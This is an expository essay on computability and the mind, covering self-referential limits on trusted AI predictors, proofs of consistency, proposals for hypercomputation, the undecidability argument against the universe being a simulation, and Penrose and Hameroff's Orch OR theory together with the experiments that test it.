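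The theorem is correct, but the advantage it gives people comes entirely from the assumption that `A` is accurate. `A` could also prove that *if* it is accurate, then `w` stops. People who trust `A` can conclude that `w` stops only because they make this assumption, and the definition of trust does not require them to have good evidence for it. If `A` is inaccurate and answers "always stops", then `w` loops forever and their conclusion is false.

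A second AI system that assumes `A` is accurate could give the same proof as the people. The theorem therefore shows a difference between a system and whoever trusts it, not between machines and humans. Panigrahy and Sharan expressly say that their aim differs from that of Lucas and Penrose, and that they do not claim human reasoning is superior to AI.

Much the same construction applies to a person whom others trust to be accurate. If a program could simulate the person, it could take the place of `A` in `w`. Even if no program could do this, a simple device would be enough. Suppose a motor will run forever if Anna says within the next hour that it will stop, and will otherwise stop when the hour ends. Her colleagues trust her never to make a false claim, so they can conclude that it will stop, but Anna cannot say so during the hour without being wrong.

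But Anna can easily work out what will happen as long as she keeps quiet, and she could write the answer on paper that the device does not detect. So someone can know an answer without being able to give it. An AI system might likewise answer correctly if someone asked about `w` in different words, because `w` runs the system on only one question. Panigrahy and Sharan would treat the system with the reworded question as a new system, for which a programmer could write a new version of `w`.

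They also prove a version with a time limit, for questions that a computer can always settle eventually. The program runs `A` on the question of whether the program itself will stop within *T* steps, then stops if the answer is no and loops forever otherwise. If `A` is accurate, the program does not stop within *T* steps, and anyone who trusts `A` can prove this in a few lines, however large *T* is. But if `A` answered "no" in noticeably fewer than *T* steps, the program would stop in time to make the answer false. So `A` must either take almost *T* steps or abstain. Unlike the halting theorem, this result does not depend on unlimited memory.

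Another version replaces accuracy with *calibration*. Panigrahy and Sharan call a system calibrated if, whenever it has a positive probability of answering "halts" for a program, that probability is within 0.25 of the program's actual probability of halting. They impose the same condition on "does not halt". They then construct a program that runs the system on the program's own text many times, loops forever if more than half the answers are "halts", and otherwise stops. Any positive probability of answering "halts" for this program is too far from its actual probability of halting, so a calibrated system never gives that answer, and the program stops with a probability of at least 99%.

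Panigrahy and Sharan's conclusion that the system must always abstain does not quite follow, because their definition would also let it answer "does not halt" up to about a quarter of the time. More importantly, they use "calibrated" in an unusual sense. A weather forecaster is normally called calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Panigrahy and Sharan instead require the probability to be approximately right for every program, including one built to make it wrong. A system that fails their test could still be calibrated in the ordinary sense.

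### Verifying consistency one proof at a time

Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, argues that a formal system can verify its own consistency, though in a different sense from Gödel's. One of his examples is the system PA_ω from the section on Lucas, which consists of PA together with Con(PAₙ) for every whole number *n*. Any proof in PA_ω is finite, so it uses only finitely many of these extra axioms and is therefore a proof in some PAₙ. Since Con(PAₙ) is an axiom of PA_ω, PA_ω can prove that this proof does not end in 0 = 1. PA_ω can also prove that this method works for every proof in PA_ω.

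Artemov calls a recipe of this kind, together with a proof that it always works, a *selector proof*. His main theorem provides one for PA. The recipe is a program that takes any number *x* and returns a proof in PA that *x* does not encode a proof of 0 = 1. PA can prove that the program succeeds for every *x*.

No formula of arithmetic defines truth for all arithmetical statements, but for each level of complexity there is a formula that defines truth for statements up to that level. Given a proof, the program therefore finds how complex the proof's statements are and selects a formula that covers them all. It then uses the formula to show, line by line, that every statement in the proof is true. Since 0 = 1 is not true, the proof cannot end with it.

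Artemov accepts Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and PA still does not prove Con(PA). PA proves that for every *x*, there is a proof in PA that *x* does not encode a proof of 0 = 1. To derive Con(PA), the statement that no *x* encodes such a proof, PA would have to infer that all these provable claims are true because it proves them, and Löb's theorem rules out that kind of inference.

In Artemov's view this does not matter, because Con(PA) is a stronger claim than consistency. The axioms of PA also hold in some unintended structures that contain infinite "numbers" besides the ordinary ones. In some of these structures, an infinite number satisfies PA's definition of a proof of 0 = 1, although it does not correspond to any real proof. This explains why PA cannot prove Con(PA), but it is not a good reason to reject Con(PA) as a statement of consistency. Every general statement about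 numbers in PA, including Goldbach's conjecture, has unintended interpretations of this kind. On the ordinary interpretation, Con(PA) is true if and only if PA is consistent.

Artemov himself also describes a trivial selector proof. Given *x*, check whether it encodes a proof of 0 = 1. If it does not, the calculation proves that it does not. If it does, PA is inconsistent and proves everything, including the statement that *x* does not encode such a proof. PA can verify that this recipe always works, but so can inconsistent systems with enough arithmetic, so the formal result alone is no evidence of consistency. Artemov agrees, and requires a selector proof to come from a genuine mathematical argument. His own argument meets that requirement, but people have to understand it to judge it, and checking that PA verifies the recipe is not enough.

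Artemov claims that his theorem undercuts the Lucas–Penrose argument by showing that a machine can prove its own consistency. But Lucas and Penrose rely on the Gödel sentence, which he agrees PA cannot prove. For each number *n*, PA can prove that a search for a contradiction in PA finds none within *n* steps, but it doesn't need his theorem for this, because it can check the steps one at a time. PA still cannot prove that the search will never find a contradiction, though anyone who trusts PA will conclude that it won't.

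## Whether any physical process computes what a Turing machine cannot

The halting theorem applies to Turing machines, and a device that worked by some other physical means might not be subject to it. If Penrose is right about mathematicians, the human brain is such a device. Researchers have also designed artificial ones on paper. These agree with respectable physical theories, so logic alone doesn't rule them out, but each needs something infinite, such as a number with infinitely many usable digits or a computer that runs forever.

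### Neural networks with infinitely precise weights

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a number, its *weight*, that determines how strongly one unit affects another. On a physical computer, every weight has finitely many digits, but the computer scientist Hava Siegelmann studied networks whose weights can be any real numbers. If all the weights are fractions, such a network can compute only what a Turing machine can. With arbitrary real weights it can compute more, and her research group's page *Super-Turing Computation* claims that the model can solve the halting problem.

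In a simple version, all pairs of a program and an input are numbered, and *w* is the number between 0 and 1 whose *n*th binary digit is 1 if the *n*th program stops on its input and 0 otherwise. Every digit of *w* has a definite value, although no program can print them all. A network with *w* as a weight can find the *n*th digit by doubling *w* repeatedly and removing the whole-number part each time. If *w* begins 0.101 in binary, the first doubling gives 1.01, so the first digit is 1. Removing the 1 and doubling again gives 0.1, so the second digit is 0.

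The logician Martin Davis, whose 1958 book uses the term "halting problem", thought such claims misleading. In *Precision and Turing-computability* (2002), he pointed out that the networks compute ordinary computable functions of their weights. He added in another message that the weights are effectively inputs, so it is no surprise that arbitrary inputs give arbitrary outputs. A laptop with the digits of *w* on an infinite disk could also solve the halting problem by looking up the answer.

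A defender could reply that nature might supply the weight. Many physical theories describe quantities that vary continuously, and *Real Numbers and Hypercomputation* (2006) notes that most real numbers in any interval are uncomputable. If those theories are exactly right, almost every length and voltage has an uncomputable value. But an uncomputable value is useful only if it encodes answers that somebody wants. An endless series of coin tosses is almost certain to be uncomputable, and it doesn't help anyone decide halting. An engineer who wanted to set a weight to *w* would first have to know its digits.

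Noise also limits how many digits of a weight a network can use. Reading the *n*th binary digit requires a weight accurate to about one part in 2ⁿ, so noise of one part in a thousand leaves only about ten readable digits. If the weight were stored as the length of a rod of about a metre, the 116th digit would correspond to less than the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, where physicists expect the ordinary idea of length to stop applying. A network that can use only finitely many digits is equivalent to a program with a finite table.

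Siegelmann (2003) argues that the brain is an analog system, citing its ability to sift information quickly and shift attention. For example, people crossing a busy street probably won't notice a nightingale singing. These abilities may be hard to program, but they are not examples of uncomputable functions.

### A computer outside a black hole

The program `g`, which answers "runs forever" until the program under test stops, always settles on the right answer, but nobody can tell when the answer has become final. In *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times*, Etesi and Németi describe an observer who could tell. According to general relativity, two travellers who take different paths can experience different amounts of time. In some spacetimes, one traveller's endless future lies entirely in the past of a moment that another traveller reaches after a finite time. The spacetime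 around and inside a rotating black hole has this property, at least in the standard mathematical solution.

A rotating black hole has an outer horizon and, inside it, an inner one. The observer would find out whether a program halts as follows:

1. The observer and a computer start together outside the black hole. They agree on a program, an input and a coded signal.
2. The computer enters a stable circular orbit and runs the program. It sends the signal if the program stops, and otherwise never sends anything.
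3. The observer falls through the outer horizon and reaches the inner one after a finite time on his own clock. A signal that the computer sent at any moment of its endless future would have reached him by then.
4. If he has received the signal, the program stops. If he has not, it runs forever.

The black hole has to rotate (or carry an electric charge). In an ordinary black hole, the observer cannot avoid the singularity, and signals sent too late do not reach him before he hits it. The singularity in a rotating black hole is a ring, which he can miss, so he might survive to use the answer, but he could never send it back to the people outside.

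Light from other sources might look like the signal, so the observer takes a copy of the program with him. He uses the arrival time to work out when the computer would have sent the signal, then runs his copy for the number of steps the computer would have completed by then to see if it stops.

Etesi and Németi discuss several physical obstacles. Light gains energy as it falls inward, and the gain is unlimited at the inner horizon. A computer that transmitted constantly would therefore send the observer infinite energy, but a single short message delivers a finite amount. Small disturbances also grow until the inner horizon becomes a kind of singularity. Etesi and Németi cite a calculation that, for a black hole of ten million solar masses, this singularity stretches a falling object by less than one part in 10⁵⁵. They admit that the intense radiation needs more study.

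Quantum effects are a more serious problem, and Etesi and Németi leave them out of the design. The later the computer sends its signal, the shorter the signal is when it arrives, so the observer needs a clock of unlimited accuracy. Such accuracy may be meaningless below the Planck time of about 10⁻⁴³ seconds. Physicists also expect black holes to evaporate. A black hole of ten million solar masses would last about 10⁸⁸ years, in which time a computer performing 10¹⁸ steps per second would complete fewer than 10¹¹⁵ steps. BB(6) is far larger than that, so the observer could not conclude from silence that even a six-state machine runs forever. The computer would also need unlimited memory and energy.

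General relativity may exclude the arrangement even without quantum effects. In any spacetime of this kind, the complete state of the universe at one time does not determine everything that happens later. Penrose's *strong cosmic censorship conjecture* is roughly that physically reasonable spacetimes do not have this defect. If it is true, the observer cannot rely on the inner horizon. Conversely, *A proof of the Geroch-Horowitz-Penrose formulation of the strong cosmic censor conjecture* (2012) finds that every spacetime with the defect is, in a generalised sense, suitable for such a computer.

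Etesi and Németi establish that the limits of possible machines depend on which physical theory one assumes. They do not show that anyone could build this machine, and they say that quantum effects might prevent it from working. *Definability as Hypercomputational Effect* quotes Davis, who finds the theoretical question interesting but says that a usable physical version of an uncomputable function "would require a revolutionary new physical theory".

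### Quantum computers and quantum materials

Standard quantum computers do not need such a theory, and they are not hypercomputers. A classical program can represent the state of *n* quantum bits by 2ⁿ numbers, update them at every step, and calculate the probability of each outcome to any desired accuracy. The simulation quickly becomes impractical as *n* grows, since 50 quantum bits already require about 10¹⁵ numbers. Quantum computers can solve some problems, such as factoring large numbers, much faster than any known classical method, but they compute no new functions. The only exception would be a quantum computer whose components had uncomputable settings, and Davis's objection applies to that as well.

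Quantum physics contains undecidable questions. The *spectral gap* of a material is the difference between its lowest energy and the next lowest, and it determines much of how the material behaves at low temperatures. Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, proved that no program can decide, from a description of the forces between the particles in a material, whether it has a gap. They describe an imaginary material for each case of the halting problem, and whether the material has a gap depends on whether the program stops. For any consistent axioms of mathematics that a program can list, there is also a material of this kind that cannot be proved from those axioms either to have a gap or to lack one.

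Measuring the gap in a finite sample of such a material would not solve the halting problem. The theorem concerns how the gap behaves as the sample grows without limit, and the gap of any finite sample is computable, at least in principle. A sample can reflect that a program halts only if it is large enough to encode the whole run, and nobody can compute in advance how large that is. To solve the halting problem, a physicist would need an infinite sample, much as Etesi and Németi's observer needs a computer with an infinite future.

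The same distinction arises in proofs about another property of quantum materials. A material is *frustration-free* if a single state minimises the energy of every local interaction. A program can check this exactly for a sample of any given size. *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (2026) studies whether ZFC can prove that a material is frustration-free at every size. Similarly, Peano arithmetic can check that any given proof in it does not end in a contradiction, but it cannot prove its own consistency, which is the general statement that no proof does.

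An undecidable question about a physical system does not imply that the system does anything uncomputable. A computer running an ordinary program is a physical system whose long-run behaviour is undecidable, if one ignores the limit on its memory. A hypercomputer would have to answer every question in an undecidable class, each within a finite time.

### The argument that the universe cannot be simulated

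Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, claim that undecidability makes it logically impossible for the universe to be a computer simulation. In outline, they argue:

1. A complete theory of physics that computers could work with would be a consistent formal system that contains arithmetic.
2. By Gödel's first theorem, there are truths that this system cannot prove. By a theorem of Tarski's, the system cannot define truth for its own statements.
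3. A complete account of nature must therefore add a "truth predicate" from outside the system. No program can list the truths that it certifies.
4. This predicate is "actualized in nature", as the curved geometry of general relativity is.
5. A simulation follows an algorithm, so it would leave out whatever depends on the predicate. The universe is therefore not a simulation.

The first two steps are reasonable if we grant that a final theory would take this form. But Faizal and colleagues define the truths in step 2 as statements that are true of the whole numbers. Gödel's theorem supplies such statements, for example that a certain program never stops. Faizal and colleagues say that these correspond to physical facts, such as the exact internal state of a black hole, but they don't derive any such fact from the theorem.

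They also misstate a theorem of Gregory Chaitin's about *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that prints a given text. Chaitin showed that a formal system cannot prove, of any particular text, that its complexity is above a certain limit. They say instead that a formal system cannot decide any statement whose own complexity exceeds a certain limit. That is false, because if *n* is a number with a trillion random digits, the statement "*n* = *n*" is extremely complex but trivial to prove.

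The main difficulty is in inferring from the existence of unprovable truths that there is a process no algorithm can follow. *Provability vs. Execution* (Redden, 2025), a short independent comment, illustrates this with John Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Some patterns behave like Turing machines, so no program can decide for every pattern whether it eventually settles down. Yet any laptop can compute the next generation, because applying the rules doesn't require answering that question.

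A hypothetical universe that consists only of the Game of Life can test the whole argument. A formal theory of this universe would contain arithmetic, so some truths would be beyond what the theory could prove. By the reasoning of Faizal and colleagues, the universe would then need a truth predicate that no algorithm can capture, and nobody could simulate it. But people simulate the Game of Life all the time, so the reasoning must be wrong.

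Faizal and colleagues could answer that a simulation never outputs whether a pattern will eventually settle down, so it leaves out a truth about the universe. But the universe contains no such output either. A simulation that ran forever would include every event in every generation, leaving nothing else to reproduce.

Redden says the missing premise is that hypercomputation occurs in nature. If a physical process's next state depended on the answer to an undecidable question, no algorithm could simulate the process. Faizal and colleagues cite the undecidability of the spectral gap and similar results as empirical support, but these are theorems about idealised models with computable rules. They also suggest, following Penrose, that gravity causes quantum states to collapse in a way no algorithm can reproduce, but they do not identify a function that this collapse would compute and a Turing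 machine could not.

Another reply, the blog post *Undecidability Does Not Kill Simulation*, also separates limits on deciding questions from limits on carrying out rules, and adds that this is no evidence that people do live in a simulation. *Spacetime singularities and incompleteness* (2026) replies that if a physical theory cannot prove a statement physicists need, they can adopt different axioms that do prove it. The new theory would also have unprovable truths, but a theory can predict the results of experiments without proving every truth of arithmetic.

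Smith and Stocks call the appeal to non-algorithmic understanding "a promissory note issued against an unidentified bank". They worry that this appeal would protect a theory of everything from refutation, because the theory's supporters could describe any failure of calculation as something beyond algorithms. They would prefer physicists to accept undecidability as permanent.

Aatif Khan, whom Faizal and colleagues thank in their paper, defended the paper in the same journal. His *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything* (2026) proposes that non-algorithmic understanding belongs to nature itself, and that human minds are local examples of it. This removes the impression that the universe depends on human beings but does not supply Redden's missing premise.

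### What could count as evidence

If someone offered a sealed box said to answer every halting question, people could only ever get finitely many answers from it, and an ordinary program could give the same answers from a table. Many of the answers would also be hard to check, because running a program cannot confirm that it never stops, and a program that does stop may take longer than the universe will last.

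Finite data therefore cannot establish hypercomputation by themselves. They can't rule it out either, because the claim that every physical process is computable also covers infinitely many cases. But scientists often accept general laws on finite evidence, and could do so here. For this reason, Etesi and Németi rest their claim on theory. By their definition, a device computes a function if an accepted physical theory and the device's design together imply that it would give the right output for every input.

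The best evidence would then be a theory that had passed many other tests and implied that the box was always right. The theory's success would have to depend on its uncomputable part. Existing theories use real numbers with infinitely many digits, but a theory with extremely small discrete steps might fit all the same measurements, so the success of existing theories is weak evidence that nature contains such numbers.

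The box's record could add some support. People could ask it about the six-state Turing machines whose halting nobody has settled, then compare its answers with proofs that mathematicians find later. A single program that halted after the box had answered "never" would refute the claim. A long run of correct answers would count in the box's favor, but a well-designed program might produce one too.

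But to be right about every program of up to *N* binary digits, such a program must itself be about *N* digits long, like the deciders for machines with limited memory. So the longer the programs that the box handled correctly, the more information a hidden program would need. If engineers opened the box and found no room for that much information, the physical theory would become the better explanation. This would be evidence only as far as people could check the box's answers, and they could probably never check all of them, even for fairly small *N*.

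### Oracles and predictors that are part of the universe

Suppose the box works. A program that can consult it is an *oracle machine*, an idea Turing introduced in 1939. The box answers questions about ordinary programs, but no oracle machine with this box can solve the halting problem for all oracle machines with the same box. The proof is the one from the first section, with oracle machines in place of ordinary programs.

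Here is a specific question that remains out of reach:

```
program t(p):
    for n = 0, 1, 2, ...
        ask the oracle whether p stops on input n
        if the answer is no, stop
```

This program stops if and only if `p` runs forever on some input. Deciding whether `t` stops for every `p` would require deciding which programs stop on every input, and even a program that may change its answers cannot do that. An oracle machine can't do it either, because an ordinary program can imitate the machine in the limit. The program uses `g` in place of the oracle and starts again whenever `g` changes an answer. The machine makes only finitely many queries before it finishes, so eventually `g` answers them all correctly and the imitation settles on the same result.

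A stronger oracle would answer the question about `t`, but machines that used it would have their own halting problem, and so on without end. Etesi and Németi give a more general reason why no physics could remove every limit. Any description of a device is finite, so there are only as many possible descriptions as there are whole numbers. There are more functions on the whole numbers than descriptions, so some functions have no device that computes them. The regress of oracles also affects Lucas's argument. If it showed that the mind is not a Turing machine, similar steps would show that the mind is not a Turing machine with a halting oracle either.

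In *Physical limits of inference*, David Wolpert (2007) observes that measuring, predicting and remembering share a structure, in which somebody sets up a device, specifies a question about the universe and obtains an answer. He proves that such devices face limits because they are part of the universe they are used to answer questions about. These limits do not depend on computability.

Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All* explains the proof with Laplace's demon, an imaginary intellect that knows the position and velocity of every particle and calculates the future from them. Suppose the demon is part of the universe, and somebody asks it whether its answer to this very question will be "no". If it answers "yes", it is wrong because it did not answer "no", and if it answers "no", it is wrong because it did. Neither knowing all the laws of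 physics nor having a halting oracle would let it answer correctly.

Wolpert also defines *strong inference devices*, rough counterparts of a Turing machine that can run any program, and proves that no universe can contain more than one. A simple case suggests why. If two machines could each perfectly predict the other's next answer, an engineer could set the first to give the same answer as the second, and the second to give the opposite answer to the first, and they could not both succeed.

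Aaronson told Scientific American that this sort of constraint had "always seemed pretty obvious" to him and would probably have seemed so to Laplace, but that it was useful to spell out the assumptions. The demon's question is contrived. It resembles the question about Anna and the motor, which her colleagues could answer although she could not. Another predictor in the same universe might well be able to predict the demon's answer.

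## Penrose's physics of the brain and what it would show about consciousness

Penrose concluded from his Gödelian arguments that mathematicians can do something no Turing machine can. He also thinks the brain obeys the laws of physics, so he had to find a physical process in it that no program can simulate. Well-understood physics offers few candidates, because programs can calculate the behaviour of electric currents, chemical reactions and undisturbed quantum systems very accurately, given enough time. He looked instead to the collapse of quantum states, which physicists do not yet understand.

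### Gravity and the collapse of quantum states

In quantum theory, an object can be in a *superposition* of states, for example in two places at once. While nothing disturbs the object, its state changes according to the Schrödinger equation, which a program can solve. But anyone who measures the object's position finds it in one place. In the textbook account, the measurement makes the superposition *collapse* to one of its states at random, with probabilities that the theory supplies. The theory does not specify exactly what counts as a measurement, and some physicists doubt that collapse happens at all. Penrose thinks collapse is a real event that needs no observer.

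Penrose needs outcomes that are neither random nor computable. Randomness alone would not be enough, because any program that tosses coins has at most an even chance of answering some halting questions correctly. Penrose's collaborator Hameroff (1998) described the outcomes as "neither totally deterministic nor random", because he thought a non-computable factor in the structure of spacetime influences them.

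Penrose's proposed cause of collapse is gravity. Mass curves spacetime, so an object in two places at once would produce a superposition of two different curvatures. He argues that the flow of time is not well defined in such a superposition, which makes it unstable. He estimates its lifetime as

τ ≈ ħ / E,

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. To find E, one subtracts one arrangement of the mass from the other and calculates the gravitational self-energy of the difference:

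E = (G/2) ∬ δρ(r) δρ(r′) / |r − r′| dr dr′.

Here G is Newton's constant and δρ is the difference in density at each point. A larger mass gives a larger E and a shorter lifetime. The physicist Lajos Diósi had derived a similar formula in a different way.

A carbon nucleus, for example, has a mass *m* of 2 × 10⁻²⁶ kilograms and a radius *r* of about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres. If it is in two places about one radius apart, E is roughly G*m*²/*r*, or 10⁻⁴⁷ joules, and the superposition would last about 10¹³ seconds, or 300,000 years. Large objects would collapse much faster. *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse* (Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues, 2021) gives a lifetime of 0.002 to 0.013 seconds for a mirror of 10⁻¹² kilograms in an experiment that Penrose and others have proposed. Published definitions of E differ by a factor of up to 8π, or about 25, so all such lifetimes are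 approximate.

### Microtubules as the site of collapse

Penrose's first book on the subject did not identify a part of the brain where such collapses could affect thought. Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthetist who had long studied the internal structure of cells, read the book and thought microtubules "fit the bill perfectly", as he recalls in *Orch OR*. Microtubules are hollow tubes about 25 nanometres wide that help cells keep their shape and move materials around. Their walls usually consist of 13 columns of the protein tubulin, and a neuron contains roughly a billion tubulins.

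In the mid-1990s Penrose and Hameroff published the theory of *orchestrated objective reduction*, or Orch OR. "Objective reduction" is Penrose's term for collapse without an observer. *Consciousness in the universe* (Hameroff and Penrose, 2014) proposes that the tubulins in many neurons enter a shared superposition while the neurons combine their inputs. Other proteins attached to the microtubules tune, or "orchestrate", this quantum process. When the superposition reaches Penrose's limit, it collapses, which produces a moment of conscious experience and influences which neurons fire.

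Penrose's rule gives an estimate of how many tubulins this would take. A tubulin has about the mass of 9,000 carbon nuclei. If each nucleus is in two places about one radius apart, as in the example above, a tubulin contributes about 10⁻⁴³ joules to E. Then 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins contribute about 2 × 10⁻³³ joules, and their shared superposition lasts about 50 milliseconds. McQueen reports in *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?* (2023) that Hameroff and Penrose got the same number of tubulins from a lifetime of 25 milliseconds, the period of the 40-cycle-per-second brain rhythms they associate with consciousness. McQueen adds that they spread these tubulins over about 20,000 neurons. That requires one tubulin in a thousand (0.1%) to take part, though McQueen gives the share as 0.001%.

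The calculation shows that the theory's numbers are consistent with each other, but it doesn't show that such superpositions occur. It also has no bearing on uncomputability. Penrose's rule gives the time of a collapse but not its outcome, and that time can be worked out on a calculator. Donadi and colleagues note that the simplest assumption, which Penrose has used, is that collapses happen at random moments, like the decay of radioactive atoms. A program with a source of random numbers could simulate such collapses.

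Hameroff and Penrose take Gödel's theorem to show that understanding depends on something non-computable, and then ask what in the brain it could be. Their physics therefore depends on the Gödelian arguments and provides no independent support for them. As Chalmers observes, a reader who rejects those arguments has little reason left to think that physics is uncomputable. Penrose would also need the outcomes of quantum collapses to be related to mathematical truth, since an uncomputable influence that had nothing to do with mathematics would not help anyone prove theorems. Nobody has proposed a law that would connect the two.

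### Whether quantum states can last in a warm brain

A shared superposition in the brain would have to survive long enough to reach Penrose's limit. Superpositions are fragile because the surroundings interact differently with each of their states. If an ion is in two places and a water molecule bounces off it, the molecule's path afterwards depends on where the ion was, so the two possibilities can no longer interfere with each other in any observable way. Physicists call this process *decoherence*.

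Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, estimated how fast quantum superpositions break down in the brain. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its outer membrane, so a neuron that was both firing and not firing would have a million ions on both sides at once. Collisions with other ions and with water would destroy this superposition in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. For microtubules, Tegmark considered a kink, which is a disturbance that travels along the tube carrying about a thousand units of electric charge. If the kink were in two places more than a tube's width apart, the electric force from a single nearby ion would destroy the superposition in about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Both times are far shorter than a thought, which takes between a hundredth of a second and a second, so Tegmark concluded that the brain's thinking is a classical process.

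Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, agreed with Tegmark about neurons but objected that no version of Orch OR involves a kink in two places at once. In Orch OR, each tubulin is in a superposition of two shapes, and the positions of its atomic nuclei differ between them by only about the width of a nucleus. This is about ten million times less than the distance Tegmark assumed, so the two states have almost the same effect on a nearby ion. They also treated tubulin as a dipole (positive and negative charges side by side) and allowed for the way water weakens electric forces. They calculated that the superposition would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They suggested that ordered water and a gel of the protein actin might shield bundles of microtubules and extend this to between 10 and 100 milliseconds. The gel would turn liquid again after each collapse,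 so that the microtubules could exchange signals with the rest of the cell.

The smaller distance is a fair correction, but it doesn't show that the superpositions would last long enough for the theory. Their calculation uses the dipole of one tubulin, while the theory requires at least a billion tubulins in a shared state. The surroundings have more ways to disturb a larger shared state, so without further protection it would last much less time than a single tubulin's superposition. They also object that in Tegmark's formula superpositions last longer at higher temperatures, the opposite of what experiments find. However, Tegmark chose that part of the formula to give a long lifetime at body temperature, so its failure near absolute zero does little to help the theory in a warm brain.

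Hameroff and Penrose wrote in 2014 that recent versions of the theory no longer use changes in tubulin's shape, partly because moving atomic nuclei takes energy and produces heat. These versions use only tubulin's electric dipole states, so neither of the earlier calculations describes the current theory exactly. Outside opinion has mostly remained sceptical. *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* (2007) agreed with Tegmark, and *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* (2025) still lists the survival of quantum coherence in the warm, noisy brain as a key challenge for Orch OR.

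This dispute is only about whether large quantum states last in the brain. If they do not, Orch OR is wrong, however collapse works. If they do, the brain might be a kind of quantum computer, but a standard quantum computer can compute only what a Turing machine can.

### The search for radiation from collapse

Donadi and colleagues tested gravitational collapse itself. Creating a superposition of something as heavy as the mirror is still too difficult, so they looked for a side effect. If collapses happen at random, they constantly jolt the particles in ordinary matter, and jolted charged particles give off radiation. If the mass of each nucleus is less spread out, collapse is faster and there is more radiation.

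The team placed a germanium crystal eight centimetres across in the Gran Sasso laboratory, under a mountain in Italy that blocks nearly all cosmic rays, and surrounded it with copper and lead. In about 62 days the detector recorded 576 events in the chosen energy range. A simulation of known radioactive sources predicted 506, and the researchers did not consider the difference convincing evidence of collapse. They calculated that the mass of a nucleus must be spread over more than 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ metres. Penrose had suggested using the natural quantum spread of the nucleus, which in this crystal is about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres. The team's formula predicts roughly 140,000 extra events for that value.

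The experiment therefore excludes one version of the theory, but popular accounts often claim more. Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), most of whom worked on the experiment, explain in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* that the predicted radiation comes from equations Diósi added to describe how collapse happens. The experiment rules out those equations with Penrose's value for the spread, but not with a larger spread. XENONnT, a dark matter detector, has since raised the minimum allowed spread to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres. Penrose's rule for the lifetime predicts no radiation by itself, so the experiment did not test it.

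A larger spread would be a serious problem for Orch OR. If collapse is slower, more tubulins must take part for it to happen within 25 milliseconds. According to McQueen, several members of the Gran Sasso team and a colleague calculated that Diósi's model would now require 4 × 10²³ tubulins in 4 × 10¹⁷ neurons. A human brain has only about 10¹¹ neurons.

McQueen accepts the calculation but points out that Hameroff and Penrose never adopted Diósi's model. Penrose thinks that collapse is instantaneous and acts backwards in time, so that the particle was always in roughly one place and nothing jolts it. This avoids the radiation, but Penrose has not yet expressed the idea in exact equations, so it is hard to test. McQueen thinks the problems with the existing models make it reasonable to wait for better concepts, which is a good reason to keep working on the theory but not evidence for it.

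These experiments bear on collapse but not on uncomputability, because the model they tested assumes that collapse is random. Even if physicists observed a mirror's superposition collapse after exactly the time Penrose predicts, they would still need to show that no program using random numbers could produce the same outcomes.

### Experiments on microtubules and anaesthetics

Supporters of Orch OR have also looked directly for quantum effects in microtubules. In 2024 a team that included the physicist Majed Chergui reported *superradiance* in networks of tryptophan, one of the building blocks of tubulin. In superradiance, many molecules absorb and emit light together. Theorists had predicted the effect, and it occurred in a warm environment where many physicists would not have expected it. This is good evidence for a collective quantum effect in protein. But the molecules were responding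 to ultraviolet light, and the experiment did not show that tubulins share a superposition for many milliseconds, as Orch OR requires.

Other experiments involve anaesthetics, which reversibly remove consciousness. Gregory Scholes and Aarat Kalra at Princeton used lasers to excite molecules in tubulin. The energy spread through microtubules farther than they expected, and anaesthetics reduced the effect. Jack Tuszyński, who co-wrote the reply to Tegmark, found that anaesthetics shorten the time over which microtubules re-emit trapped light. Critics of the Princeton result point out that energy and particles can also spread in complicated ways under classical physics. Tuszyński said his group was not yet ready to interpret its result physiologically.

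In 2024, Michael Wiest's group at Wellesley College gave rats epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules. Rats that had received the drug took on average 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness under the anaesthetic isoflurane. This suggests that microtubules play some part in anaesthesia, although the drug might have worked in another way. Anaesthetics also act on many parts of a cell, and one study found that halothane attached to tubulin and about three dozen other proteins.

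Even if anaesthetics work partly through microtubules, the reason could be classical, since neurons need microtubules to transport materials and maintain their connections. The rat experiment therefore provides evidence about what microtubules do in the brain, but only indirect evidence about quantum effects, which the experiments with light examine more directly. None of these experiments measures gravitational collapse or tests for a function that a Turing machine cannot compute.

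### Penrose's four positions and Chalmers's three questions

Suppose that Penrose turned out to be right about the physics. It would still be unclear what this implied about consciousness, because whether a program can imitate the brain and whether a computer can have experiences are different questions. Penrose divides the possible views into four:

- **A:** All thinking is computation, and carrying out the right computations is enough to produce conscious awareness.
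- **B:** The brain's physical activity produces awareness. A computer could simulate this activity, but the simulation would not be aware.
- **C:** The right physical activity produces awareness, and no computer could even simulate it properly.
- **D:** Nobody can explain awareness in physical, computational or any other scientific terms.

C is Penrose's view. Chalmers argues that the list mixes three questions: what it takes to simulate the brain's activity, what it takes to produce awareness, and what it takes to explain awareness. For each, one can answer that computation is enough, that it takes physics beyond computation, or that even physics is not enough. C differs from A and B on the first question, and A differs from B and C on the second. D concerns only the third, so someone can consistently combine it with any of the others. Chalmers accepts both A and D. He thinks the right computation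 would produce awareness, but that neither computation nor physics can explain why.

Penrose's Gödelian arguments address only the first question. If they succeeded, they would rule out A and B as general accounts of the mind, because both imply that a computer can simulate the brain. They would not explain experience. Penrose finds it hard to see why computation should give rise to an inner life. Chalmers replies that it is just as hard to see why a quantum process in microtubules should. A device that solved the halting problem by consulting an uncomputable number could do something no computer can, but this would be no reason to think that it felt anything.

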